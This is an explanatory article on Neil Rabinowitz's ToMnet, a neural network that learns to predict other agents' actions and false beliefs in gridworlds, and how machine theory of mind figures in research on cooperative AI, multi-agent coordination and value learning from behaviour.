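# Neil Rabinowitz's machine theory of mind in arguments about cooperative AI and multi-agent safety

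## How ToMnet learns to predict other agents

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what another agent believes, wants and intends, and to use this to predict its behaviour. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, an ape or a program moving through a simulated maze. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978 in a paper on chimpanzees, and developmental psychologists then used it to study how children come to understand other people. Machine theory of mind is the same ability in a machine, whether learned or programmed. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) gave this name to the learned kind in *Machine Theory of Mind*. They built ToMnet, a neural network that learns from observations of other agents to predict what they will do, including when they act on mistaken beliefs.

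In AI safety, some researchers expect machines that model other minds to cooperate better or to be better at learning what people value. Others expect the same skill to make machines better at deceiving. Some of these arguments build on the 2018 ToMnet paper, while others never mention it.

Neil Rabinowitz, the paper's lead author, worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The ML Anthology page *Rabinowitz, Neil* lists five of his conference papers from 2017 to 2022. When ToMnet came out, he told New Scientist that machines that understand others better could interpret requests better, explain what they are doing and adapt their answers to the person asking (Revell, 2018, *DeepMind AI is learning to understand the ‘thoughts’ of others*). He does not seem to have published a view on AI risk itself or on the research agendas for cooperative AI. The closest he comes is in a paper on another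 subject, *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (Rabinowitz, 2019), which showed that networks trained to be fast learners pick up the parts of a task in a different order from ordinary networks. He thought this could matter for evaluating the safety of deployed systems. He also connected it to value alignment, the problem of getting machines to pursue what people want, because people who teach machines need an accurate picture of how those machines learn.

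### The Sally-Anne test and meta-learning

The best-known test of theory of mind concerns false belief, a belief about the world that is wrong. In the Sally-Anne test, which goes back to experiments of 1983 and 1985, Sally leaves an object in one place and goes away, and Anne moves it. A child who has watched all this is asked where Sally will look. To answer correctly that she will look in the old place, the child must distinguish what Sally knows from what they know themselves. Most children manage this from around age four. Infants and apes cannot answer in words, so experimenters track where they look in anticipation, or whether they show surprise when someone acts unexpectedly. On those measures, infants and apes also seem to expect others to act on false beliefs. Rabinowitz and his co-authors borrowed this indirect approach because the first version of ToMnet could predict actions but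 had no way to report a belief.

Earlier programs that reasoned about other agents mostly relied on a hand-written model, typically of a planner that pursues its goal with some noise. One such approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses an agent's actions to infer the reward it pursues. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted the observer to learn the model itself, so they used meta-learning, which trains a network on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019), a DeepMind report that Rabinowitz co-wrote, illustrates the idea with mazes. If an agent trains in many different mazes instead of one, it learns a strategy for exploring new mazes rather than the solution to a particular maze. ToMnet applies the same idea to predicting agents, with each new agent as a new task.

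### Three networks in one

ToMnet watches other agents and predicts their behaviour, but takes no actions itself. Every experiment takes place in a gridworld, a maze of 11×11 squares with walls and coloured objects, where an agent can step up, down, left or right, or stay put. ToMnet's input includes the whole grid and every action the agent takes, but not the agent's rewards, identity or range of vision.

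For each prediction ToMnet receives a few past episodes of one agent and the opening of a current episode in a new maze. The character net handles the past. It turns each past episode, a sequence $\tau_j$ of states and actions, into an embedding, which is a short list of numbers, and adds the lists up:

$$e_{\text{char}} = \sum_{j=1}^{N_{\text{past}}} f_\theta(\tau_j)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a neural network with learned weights $\theta$, and $N_{\text{past}}$ is the number of past episodes. A sum works for any number of episodes. With no past episodes, the embedding is zero, and ToMnet's predictions rely only on what it has learned about agents in general.

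The mental state net, $g_\phi$, reads the current episode up to the step before the prediction, along with the character embedding:

$$e_{\text{mental}} = g_\phi\left(\tau^{\text{current}}_{0:t-1},\ e_{\text{char}}\right)$$

An agent's character covers what stays the same from one maze to the next, such as its preferred object, while its mental state covers what changes within an episode, such as what it has already seen.

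The prediction net takes both embeddings and the current state of the maze, $x_t$, and outputs a probability for each of the five actions:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid x_t,\ e_{\text{char}},\ e_{\text{mental}})$$

The symbol $\hat{\pi}$ is an estimate of the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions. In most of the experiments, the prediction net also outputs the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode, and a successor representation, which is a map of the squares the agent will occupy from now on, with sooner visits given more weight.

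Training adjusts all three networks together. The loss for an action is $-\log \hat{\pi}(a_t)$, which is small when ToMnet gave a high probability to what the agent then did. The object and position predictions have their own losses, with equal weight. Since the agents are unlabeled and change from one example to the next, the networks' weights mostly capture what agents have in common, and information specific to one agent has to pass through the embeddings. Rabinowitz and his co-authors call the learned weights a general theory of mind and the embedding an agent-specific one. They compare the first to a Bayesian prior, which is what an observer expects before seeing any data, and the second to a posterior, which is what the observer expects afterward.

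### Random agents, where the right answer is known

The comparison is exact enough to check in the simplest experiment. Each agent there ignores the maze and picks its actions at random from a fixed list of five probabilities. The researchers drew these lists from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of probabilities, with one adjustable number, the concentration $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ almost every agent has one action that it takes nearly all the time. At $\alpha = 3$ agents spread their choices more evenly. For each such "species" they trained a ToMnet on 1,000 agents, with between zero and ten single-step observations of each. (They left out the mental state net here, and the character net combined the observations with a recurrent network instead of a sum.)

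An ideal observer's prediction takes a few lines to work out. Before any observation each action has probability 1/5, by symmetry. The Dirichlet density of a list $p$ is proportional to $\prod_a p_a^{\alpha-1}$. Suppose the agent steps left once. By Bayes' rule the density gets an extra factor $p_{\text{left}}$, which gives another Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha + 1$ in place of $\alpha$ for "left". The mean probability of an action is its own parameter divided by the sum of all five, so

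$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{one left}) = \frac{\alpha+1}{5\alpha+1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.01$ this is 1.01/1.05, or 0.96, and for $\alpha = 3$ it is 4/16, or 0.25. One observation makes the prediction nearly certain for the first species but barely changes it for the second. After $N$ observations, $n$ of them "left", the formula becomes $(\alpha+n)/(5\alpha+N)$, so even five lefts in a row raise the estimate for an agent of the second species only to 0.40.

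ToMnet's predictions came close to the exact curves, although nobody gave it these formulas. Ortega and colleagues give a general explanation. When a network must predict data from a source it cannot identify in advance, the Bayesian prediction gives the lowest average loss. This prediction averages over all possible sources, weighting each by how well it fits the data so far. A network that gets its loss low enough therefore behaves as if it did this calculation, although no step in it applies Bayes' rule. Their example is a coin of unknown bias, where the ideal probability of heads after $t$ tosses with $n$ heads is $(n+1)/(t+2)$, which is the Dirichlet formula with two outcomes and $\alpha = 1$. A recurrent network of 20 units, trained on such tosses, developed memory states arranged much like a table of head and tail counts.

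In a mixed population, the observer has to infer an agent's species as well as its individual behavior. Suppose half the agents come from each species. A first "left" is no evidence about species, since both give it probability 1/5. A second "left" favors the first species, which gave it probability 0.96, over the second, which gave it 0.25. The odds of the first species rise to nearly four to one, and the probability of a third "left" rises to about 0.84. If the second action had differed from the first, the probability of the first species would have dropped to about 5%. A ToMnet trained on both species at once learned to make inferences of this kind. A ToMnet trained on one species and tested on another did worse, because the accuracy of its prior depends on how closely the agents it meets resemble those it trained on.

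Rabinowitz and colleagues say that none of this should surprise anyone. They wanted to show that reasoning about other agents begins as an inference problem, and that a network can learn to solve it.

### Agents with goals

The next set of experiments used goal-directed agents. Each maze held four objects, and each agent had its own fixed rewards for consuming them, usually much higher for one object than for the others. Each step carried a penalty of 0.01, and each bump into a wall a penalty of 0.05. The agents saw the whole maze and planned their routes by value iteration, a standard algorithm for computing optimal actions.

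After watching one full episode, ToMnet predicted the agent's first step in a new maze, the object it would consume and the squares it would cross. Judged by eye, the predictions matched the true behaviour well. In a harder version, ToMnet saw only a single step from each of up to ten past mazes. Its predictions improved with more steps, but it beat chance even with none, because all such agents share some behaviour, such as leaving corners and taking the only object within reach. When the researchers limited the character embedding to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object had similar embeddings, though the training did not require ToMnet to work out rewards.

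They then gave a fifth of the agents a very high movement penalty of 0.5 per step, and these agents mostly went to the nearest object. ToMnet could distinguish the two kinds of agent from a single past episode. If an agent had made a long detour to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take something nearby again.

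The agents in these mazes followed an algorithm the researchers had written. For a richer population, they used neural networks trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error to earn reward. These agents earned the most by first reaching a special square, the subgoal, and then consuming their preferred object. There were three species. Blind agents had a memory but received only their own previous action and reward. Sighted agents without memory chose their actions using only their current view of the 5×5 grid of squares around them. The third species had both the 5×5 view and a memory.

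The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on another 120. Each set was less varied than 120 separately trained agents would be, because it came from only 30 trained networks, ten per species. The researchers turned every network into four agents by relabelling the colours in its input, so that an agent which preferred blue became one which preferred pink. All 30 networks behind the test agents were new to ToMnet. The table gives ToMnet's average loss on the test agents with and without the character and mental state nets; lower is better.

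| Parts of ToMnet in use | Next action | Object consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A uniform guess among five actions would have a loss of 1.61. With natural logarithms, the fall in loss from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability ToMnet gave to the agent's actual next step rose from about 0.33 to 0.48. Most of the improvement in predicting which object the agent will consume comes from knowing its history, and the current episode adds little. Both improve predictions of the agent's next step.

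When trained with an added penalty that pushed its embeddings to be compact, ToMnet also separated the sighted agents without memory into two clusters that its makers had not known about. One group explored by following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise, which are the two classic ways to get through a maze without remembering it.

### Agents with false beliefs

To build a Sally-Anne test, the researchers needed a world that could change without the agent seeing it. When an agent stepped on the subgoal, the four other objects instantly swapped places with probability 0.1. An agent with a 5×5 field of view sees two squares in each direction. If the swap happened within that range, the agent's behaviour often changed at once. If it happened further away, the agent took the same next step as it would have without the swap and kept heading towards an object that was no longer there.

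Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 40 agents with sight and memory, then tested it on 40 new ones. In the staged test, an agent that preferred the blue object saw it, then had to walk away from it to reach a subgoal, at which point the objects either swapped places or stayed put. The length of the walk determined whether the agent could see a swap. The researchers measured how much a swap lowered the probability that the agent would turn back towards the blue object's old location. The probability fell steeply when the agent could see the swap and did not fall when it couldn't. ToMnet predicted the same pattern, even though it observed every swap.

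A hand-built scene might happen to suit the network, so Rabinowitz and his colleagues repeated the comparison across randomly drawn mazes, each with and without a swap. The pattern held, but ToMnet misjudged the limits of the agents' sight. Only swaps within an agent's view affected its next step, whereas ToMnet predicted an effect that faded gradually with distance and extended to swaps the agent could not see. To that extent its predictions mixed what the observer knew with what the agent could know, a mild form of the mistake that the Sally-Anne test is designed to detect. ToMnet did correctly predict that agents would correct themselves later, once they came across the change. When the population included agents with fields of view from 3×3 to 9×9, it also learned to judge from past behaviour how far each agent could see.

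The researchers were most surprised by a ToMnet trained on the same agents in mazes where swaps never happened. Its predictions about swaps followed the same pattern, even though it had never seen an agent act on a false belief. It plausibly learned this from ordinary behaviour in partly hidden mazes. An agent does not head for an object it has not yet found, even when the observer can see it, so the training data contain many cases where distant objects do not affect the agent's next step. On this reading, the network learned what agents respond to, which also let it predict how they would act on false beliefs. The test cannot settle whether this amounts to a concept of belief. Rabinowitz and his colleagues credit no special feature of the architecture, and conclude that this kind of theory of mind can arise simply from watching competent agents that see only part of their world.

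Rabinowitz and his colleagues then had ToMnet predict beliefs directly. They gave the agents an extra output that reported, for each object, the probability that it was on each of the 121 squares and the probability that it was absent. ToMnet was trained on these reports alongside behaviour, then tested on predicting them from behaviour alone. It learned that agents with a narrower view more often report false beliefs. It could easily distinguish blind agents from those with a 3×3 view, but could barely distinguish those with a 7×7 view from those with a 9×9 view.

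The paper points out that the reports did not drive the agents' behaviour. They were read out from the same memory that the policy used, and changing a report would not have changed the agent's path. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) returned to this problem in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, training agents to rely on their own reports. One method wiped an agent's memory partway through an episode, so that it had to continue from its last message. The agents' task was to find a duck with a given label in one of four rooms. When the researchers planted a message that placed the duck in a random room, agents trained this way went there much more often than agents with an ordinary readout. ToMnet's belief experiment had no such check, so it shows that an observer can predict what an agent will report, but not how far the reports describe what caused the agent's behaviour.

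### Stated limits and foreseen uses

Rabinowitz and his colleagues present these experiments as simple illustrations. All of them took place in gridworlds, and the team names 3D environments as a next step. The observer always saw everything, whereas people often have to work out what someone else knows that they do not. Predicting beliefs required access to the agents' own reports of what they believed. The team expects this method not to scale in its current form, because people rarely get such direct information about one another and nobody can track another person's beliefs about everything. Some outsiders thought the claim to theory of mind went too far. Alan Wagner of the Georgia Tech Research Institute told Revell that the 11×11 grid was too simple to support it.

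Rabinowitz and his colleagues expect models of other agents to be important for value alignment and flexible cooperation, and to play a key part in human-machine interaction, including communication and teaching. They also present ToMnet as an interpretability tool that describes an artificial agent's behaviour in terms people can follow, without changing the agent. Of these uses, only interpretability gets anything like a test in the experiments, through the discovery of the two kinds of wall-follower. The others are forecasts, supported by citations to other people's work.

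The main text of "Machine Theory of Mind" does not discuss deception. The word occurs only in the reference list, in the title of a 1983 study of children's false beliefs. The paper mentions that a future observer might learn to tell prosocial agents from adversarial ones, but each agent in its experiments was alone in a maze, with no one to help or harm. ToMnet also only observed other agents. Rabinowitz and his colleagues saw putting it inside an agent that has to deal with others as an important next step, but they had not yet done so.

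## The argument that modelling other minds helps agents cooperate

An agent that shares a road or a kitchen with others has to act on its predictions, which ToMnet does not. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, and seven co-authors at DeepMind, argues that good predictions help such agents work together. The paper proposes a research field devoted to problems of cooperation, in which agents, whether people or machines, could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. It lists understanding, communication, commitment and institutions as four capabilities that help.

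They define understanding broadly. An agent understands when it adequately takes into account the consequences of actions, the behaviour of others, or the causes of that behaviour, such as beliefs and preferences. Even a strategy that evolved to fit other agents counts, though it involves no reasoning. Theory of mind, their term for understanding mental states, is therefore only part of understanding as they define it.

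If an agent knew another's whole strategy, meaning what the other would do in every situation, it could find and maintain any stable cooperative arrangement open to them. But Dafoe and his co-authors think agents can rarely learn a whole strategy by watching, because there are too many possible strategies and the other agent may have reasons to hide its own. It is often better to infer the private information, preferences and beliefs behind the other's behaviour. One of their examples is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone. The car needs to know whether the pedestrian is aware of it, which it can't tell just from knowing where the pedestrian wants to go.

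This resembles the thinking behind ToMnet, but the 2020 paper does not cite it. For the term "theory of mind", the paper cites the 1985 Sally-Anne study by Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues. In a passage on learning preferences, it cites Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone's 2018 survey of agents that model other agents. Dafoe and his co-authors thank Matthew Botvinick, who co-wrote the ToMnet paper, and the acknowledgements in the ToMnet paper include Kevin McKee, who later co-wrote the 2020 paper, but neither link shows that ToMnet shaped the argument. A later agenda, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), also cites Albrecht and Stone on modelling other agents and does not list ToMnet in its references.

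### A game that knowledge of preferences solves

Dafoe and his co-authors illustrate the value of understanding with a one-sided assurance game. Two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C and would like to work with Row. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

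| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row chooses D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Let $p$ be the probability, in Row's eyes, that Column chooses C. Row can then expect $p - 0.1(1-p)$ from choosing C and $1-p$ from choosing D. C is the better choice when

$$1.1p - 0.1 > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \tfrac{11}{21} \approx 0.52$$

Suppose Row puts the chance at 0.4. Row's expected payoff is then 0.34 from C and 0.6 from D, so Row chooses D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5, when each could have had 1.

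Column always does better with C, earning 1 instead of 0 if Row chooses C, and 0.5 instead of 0 if Row chooses D. If Row knows this and expects Column to act on it, Row's probability $p$ that Column will choose C rises to 1, and Row chooses C too, without any promises or changes to the rules.

Row needs only a simple model of Column's mind to reach this result. Column's best choice is the same whatever Column believes about Row, so Row can ignore those beliefs. A record of Column's past choices would work as well, if Column had chosen C often enough to raise $p$ above 0.52. The example therefore supports the claim that predicting a partner helps, but it gives no special reason to do so by modelling the partner's beliefs.

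### Where understanding falls short

Beliefs do matter in the Stag Hunt, another game in the paper. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each. One who goes for it alone gets −1.2, and one who hunts hare always gets 0. Going for the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter will do the same with a probability above 6/11, or about 0.55. The other hunter faces the same calculation, so their choice depends on what they expect the first hunter to do, which in turn depends on what they think the first hunter expects. Knowing their preferences is therefore not enough to predict their choice. Beliefs about another agent's beliefs are called recursive beliefs, and Dafoe and his co-authors cite evidence that people can follow at least seven levels of them. Their own, simpler remedy for the Stag Hunt is for one hunter to say "stag", which the other has good reason to believe.

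Agents that want the same outcome, as both hunters do, can still fail if they follow different conventions. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.

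The games so far involve common or nearly common interests, where what benefits one agent benefits the other. When interests partly conflict, understanding the other agent can be useless for cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 1 each, and two who defect get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Whatever Row expects Column to do, Row gets 0.5 more by defecting, so even a perfect model of Column gives Row no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and his co-authors note that the game, played once, has no cooperative equilibrium. They propose commitment instead, such as a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other player does. They also mention "program equilibrium", in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. This requires a great deal of mutual understanding, but it works because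 the players cannot go back on what their programs do.

Prediction becomes useful again when the players meet repeatedly with no fixed end. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, can sustain cooperation partly because other players find it easy to understand. When the last round is known, though, knowing more about the other player can reduce cooperation. In a three-round game, both players defect in the third round because there is no future to protect. If Row knows that Column knows the third round is the last, Row expects Column to defect then whatever Row does, so Row defects in the second round too. Extending this reasoning to the first round takes one more level of knowledge. Dafoe and colleagues point out that players will defect from the start if their mutual knowledge of the game's length has as many levels as the game has rounds. With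 fewer levels, the reasoning doesn't reach the first round, and some cooperation can survive.

### Agents with and without a model of their partner

Experiments can show how much modelling a partner helps an agent cooperate. Many use versions of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen and have to fetch ingredients, cook and serve without getting in each other's way. Lim, Tio and Ong (2020) reported an early one in *Improving Multi-Agent Cooperation using Theory of Mind*. Their basic agent planned its own work well but ignored its partner's intentions. A second agent used Bayes' rule to infer from the partner's last move which task the partner was heading for, and dropped that task if the partner was closer to it.

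In the experiment by Lim and his co-authors, a dish earned 150 points, minus one for every step it was late. When a person was paired with an agent that inferred its partner's intentions, the team scored about 122 points more per round than when the person was paired with a basic agent. The gain was 61 points when the partner was another intention-inferring agent, and 27 when it was a basic planner. The baseline was weak, since the basic agent ignored its partner and any agent that paid attention should do better. Lim and his co-authors also say that their agent's coordination rule amounts to comparing distances.

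Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio (2025), at SRI International, ran a test of this kind on ToMnet itself in *ToMCAT*. They cite both the ToMnet paper and the cooperative AI agenda, and they put the observer inside an agent that has to work with others, a step Rabinowitz and his co-authors had left for later. Their version of ToMnet uses only its own agent's observations to predict a teammate's next action, some features of the teammate's future behaviour, and whether the teammate likes or dislikes events such as picking up an onion. A second network uses ToMnet's embeddings to generate a plan for the whole team, and the agent replans when events diverge from the plan.

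The researchers trained cooks with seven sets of preferences. Some specialised in cooking or serving, one followed its partner around and one acted at random. The team earned 20 points per soup in episodes of 200 steps, and the table gives average scores over 500 episodes. "Known" means the agent had four past episodes showing how such a teammate behaves, and "unknown" means it had to learn this while playing.

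| What the planner received | Known teammate | Unknown teammate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 10.88 | 10.64 |
| The agent's own role | 14.24 | 14.24 |
| Its own role and ToMnet's embeddings | 23.52 | 12.52 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the embeddings. With a known teammate, the embeddings added more than nine points and the agent replanned less often, which suggests that its predictions were more accurate. With an unknown teammate, they added nothing, and the score of 12.52 was not significantly above the 10.64 of an agent with no extra information. Sequeira and colleagues suspect this is because the networks always had four past episodes to draw on during training. Even with a known teammate, the agent scored far below the 41.96 that two cooks achieved after training with each other.

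A language model can already describe what a partner might be thinking, so the simplest method is to ask it to. In *ToM2Vec*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that this helped little in Overcooked. Telling Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to consider its partner's goals and next moves before acting raised its average score only from 94.7 to 96.4 points. Their method instead trains the model to guess its partner's reasoning. Two copies play together, and one writes out its thoughts. The researchers compress these into ten vectors taken from the model's internal states, and the other copy learns to produce similar vectors from what it can see. When it plays, it generates these vectors before deciding what to do.

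This raised the Overcooked score to 106.7, although the training never rewarded the model for points. It also helped with partners the model had not trained with, raising scores by about 17 points on average when the partner was the much stronger GPT-5.4. In a negotiation game with mixed motives, the share of talks that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, compared with 68% from prompting alone. The trained model's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6.

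### When both partners model each other

Lim and his co-authors found that in their kitchens, agents gained more when both modelled their partners than when only one did. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, found that whether this happens depends on how deeply each agent reasons. They built their agents from another language model, Llama 3.3. An agent of depth 0 reacts to the situation without predicting what its partner will do. An agent of depth 1 assumes that its partner has depth 0, predicts the partner's move and responds to it. An agent of depth 2 assumes that its partner has depth 1.

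Their simplest task is a game of 15 rounds. Two agents each pick A or B, and both get five points if they pick differently. They start with the same pick, and each can see the other's last choice. Two agents of depth 0 both switch, so they match in every round. An agent of depth 1 expects its partner to switch, so it stays, and two of them also match in every round. When an agent of depth 0 plays with one of depth 1, the first switches and the second stays, so they score from the first round on. An agent of depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches, like an agent of depth 0.

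The other tasks were a small grid, where two agents had to get past each other, and a symmetrical Overcooked kitchen. Agents that ran out of time were scored as having taken the maximum number of steps.

| Depths of the two agents | A-or-B game (points, out of 75) | Grid (steps, at most 30) | Kitchen (steps, at most 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 23.4 | 96.4 |
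| 2 and 2 | 0 | 29.7 | 83.5 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 28.2 | 95.0 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 6.0 | 44.2 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 6.1 | 48.9 |

Giving one of two depth-0 agents a model of the other more than halved the time they took in the kitchen, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when both agents had the same model. Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's depth from how well each depth has predicted the partner so far. It scored at least 70 in the A-or-B game with every fixed partner. Two copies that always used the depth with the best predictions so far scored 0 together, because they kept adjusting at the same time. Copies that chose among the depths with some randomness averaged 68.

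These tasks leave unusually little room for error, since they offer few ways to coordinate and the agents are nearly deterministic. When the researchers added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, two agents of depth 0 averaged 40.5 points, and the average for a pair with depths 1 and 2 fell to 46.5.

### Beliefs or just actions

Most of these gains came from predicting what a partner would do or wanted to do. The agent built by Lim and his co-authors inferred its partner's current task. ToMCAT's version of ToMnet predicted actions, preferences and future behaviour, but omitted the original's belief reports. Mu and his co-authors define an agent's "belief" as the action it expects from its partner.

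*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to building in beliefs by design. In active inference, an agent chooses actions by weighing the outcomes it prefers against the information it expects to gain. The agent in this paper keeps its own view of the world separate from its model of what the other agent believes, and uses both to plan. The researchers tested it on a 3×3 grid. In one task, two agents had to swap corners. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest path through the centre, collided and got permanently stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the other's route and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of the same apple, which only one could eat. Without theory of mind, both headed for it. An agent with theory of mind left that apple to the other agent and found another elsewhere.

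Pitliya and colleagues present these as illustrative runs, without averages over many trials, and they gave their agent the other's goals in advance. The tasks also required little reasoning about beliefs. In the first, each agent could see where the other was, and in the second, they started with the same knowledge about the apples. An agent that assumed its partner knew what it knew could have made the same first choices.

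Sivakumaran and his co-authors tested their model's grasp of beliefs directly by stopping games of Overcooked and asking it multiple-choice questions with six options. Training raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 52.3% on what the partner thought the model was trying to do, from 53.0% to 62.3% on the partner's current task, and from 55.3% to 64.0% on the partner's next action. They also report better results on Sally-Anne-style tests. The training seems to have improved the model's grasp of beliefs, but everything else improved too, so the higher game scores could have come from any of these improvements. Another comparison suggests that beliefs were not essential in Overcooked. When they told the untrained model its partner's next action and intention, it scored 117.7, 11 points more than the trained model.

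An experiment to isolate the value of modelling beliefs would need a partner who is mistaken about something that matters to the shared task, much like the agents in ToMnet's swap test. It would also need a rival predictor that learns only from the partner's habits. The card game Hanabi partly suits such an experiment, because players see everyone's cards except their own and have to work out what the receiver will learn from a hint. The same training raised the Hanabi score from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25. But a player could also improve by learning how partners usually react to hints, without representing what they know.

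## Modelling human beliefs to learn values and to explain machines

In Overcooked, both cooks know that the team wants soup, but a machine meant to help people often has to find out what they want. Value learning is the task of inferring people's wants from their behaviour, choices or statements, so that the machine can act on them. But behaviour depends on beliefs as well as wants. Someone who opens an empty fridge, for example, probably wanted food and believed there was some inside.

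A small version of ToMnet's swap test shows how badly this can mislead an observer. An agent sees a blue object on its left and a green one on its right. The two objects swap places while the agent isn't looking, and the agent then walks left, where the blue object used to be and the green one now is. The observer saw the swap. It starts from even odds on which object the agent prefers, and assumes that 90% of the time the agent heads for the place where it expects its preferred object to be.

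Suppose the observer also assumes that the agent knows of the swap. An agent that prefers green would then go left with probability 0.9, and one that prefers blue with probability 0.1, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{prefers green} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

If the observer allows for the agent's ignorance, it assumes the agent expects blue on the left, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.9 for "prefers blue". More data of this kind makes the first observer, which ignores what the agent doesn't know, less accurate. After three such walks, each following a swap the agent didn't see, it would put the probability of "prefers green" at 0.999.

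An observer may also be unsure what the agent knows. If $q$ is the probability that the agent noticed the swap, the probability that it prefers green is $0.1 + 0.8q$. At $q = 0.5$, the observer learns nothing about the agent's preferences from its walk. The observer can look for evidence about what the agent can see, as ToMnet learned to do, or wait, since an agent that wanted blue will probably turn round when it finds green, while one that wanted green will take it.

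### Inferring rewards, with and without the person's help

Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference for a whole reward function. It usually assumes that people act optimally, or "noisily" so, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes slip at random. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people also err systematically, through biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. Random noise does not account for someone making the same mistake every time.

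According to *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method makes two less obvious assumptions, that the robot only watches and that the person acts like an expert working alone, ignoring the robot's need to learn. Designers must also decide what the robot should do with the reward it infers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a robot that adopts a person's reward as its own and learns to drink coffee instead of making it.

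In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues turned the problem into a two-player game. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but at first only the human knows what it is. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that the human therefore has a reason to act informatively, since a robot that understands the goal is more useful. For example, a cook might first pick up an ingredient that belongs to only one recipe, even if another order would be quicker. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that the optimal behaviour for someone acting alone is not optimal in this game.

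Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe experiments by Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan in which robots that interpreted human actions as attempts to teach were less robust than robots that took the actions literally. This held even when the humans were trying to teach. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, note that the cooperative game also leaves the irrational part of human behaviour unexplained, because it treats the human as acting rationally on the reward.

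ToMnet approaches other agents differently:

| Method | What it assumes about the other agent | What the observer works out |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | It acts optimally, or with random slips | A reward |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | It knows its reward and can act so as to teach it | A reward, and how to help |
| ToMnet | It resembles the agents in training | Future behaviour and, in one version, reported beliefs |

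Rabinowitz and colleagues did not require the agents to be optimal, and stressed that an agent may know less than its observer and have systematic biases. ToMnet can learn those regularities without specifying a reward. The lack of a reward is also a drawback for value learning, because a machine that copied the predicted walk would end up at the green object too, whereas a helper needs to know that the agent wanted the blue one. Armstrong and Mindermann give similar reasons for wanting a reward, namely that a machine may have to do better than the person it learns from, or act in situations where it has nothing to copy.

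ToMnet produced similar embeddings for agents with the same favourite object. Rabinowitz and his colleagues could label those clusters by preference because they had chosen the agents' rewards themselves. Nobody has a comparable record of what people value, so the embeddings alone don't fill the gap.

### The same behaviour fits opposite preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is the strongest objection to inferring values from behaviour. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality, and it turns a reward into a policy $\pi$, the rule that fixes what the person does in every situation. An observer knows at most the policy, and has to find a planner and reward function for which $p(R) = \pi$.

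Many pairs fit. Let $-p$ be a planner that does for any reward what $p$ would do for its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a rational agent that pursues $R$ and an anti-rational agent with the reverse reward behave identically. A third candidate has a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, so it has no preferences at all. In the swap example, the agent may like blue and go where it expects what it likes. It may also dislike blue and reliably go where it expects what it dislikes. If the observer assumes the second kind of planner, the 0.9 for "prefers blue" becomes 0.9 for "prefers green", and every prediction about the agent's movements stays the same.

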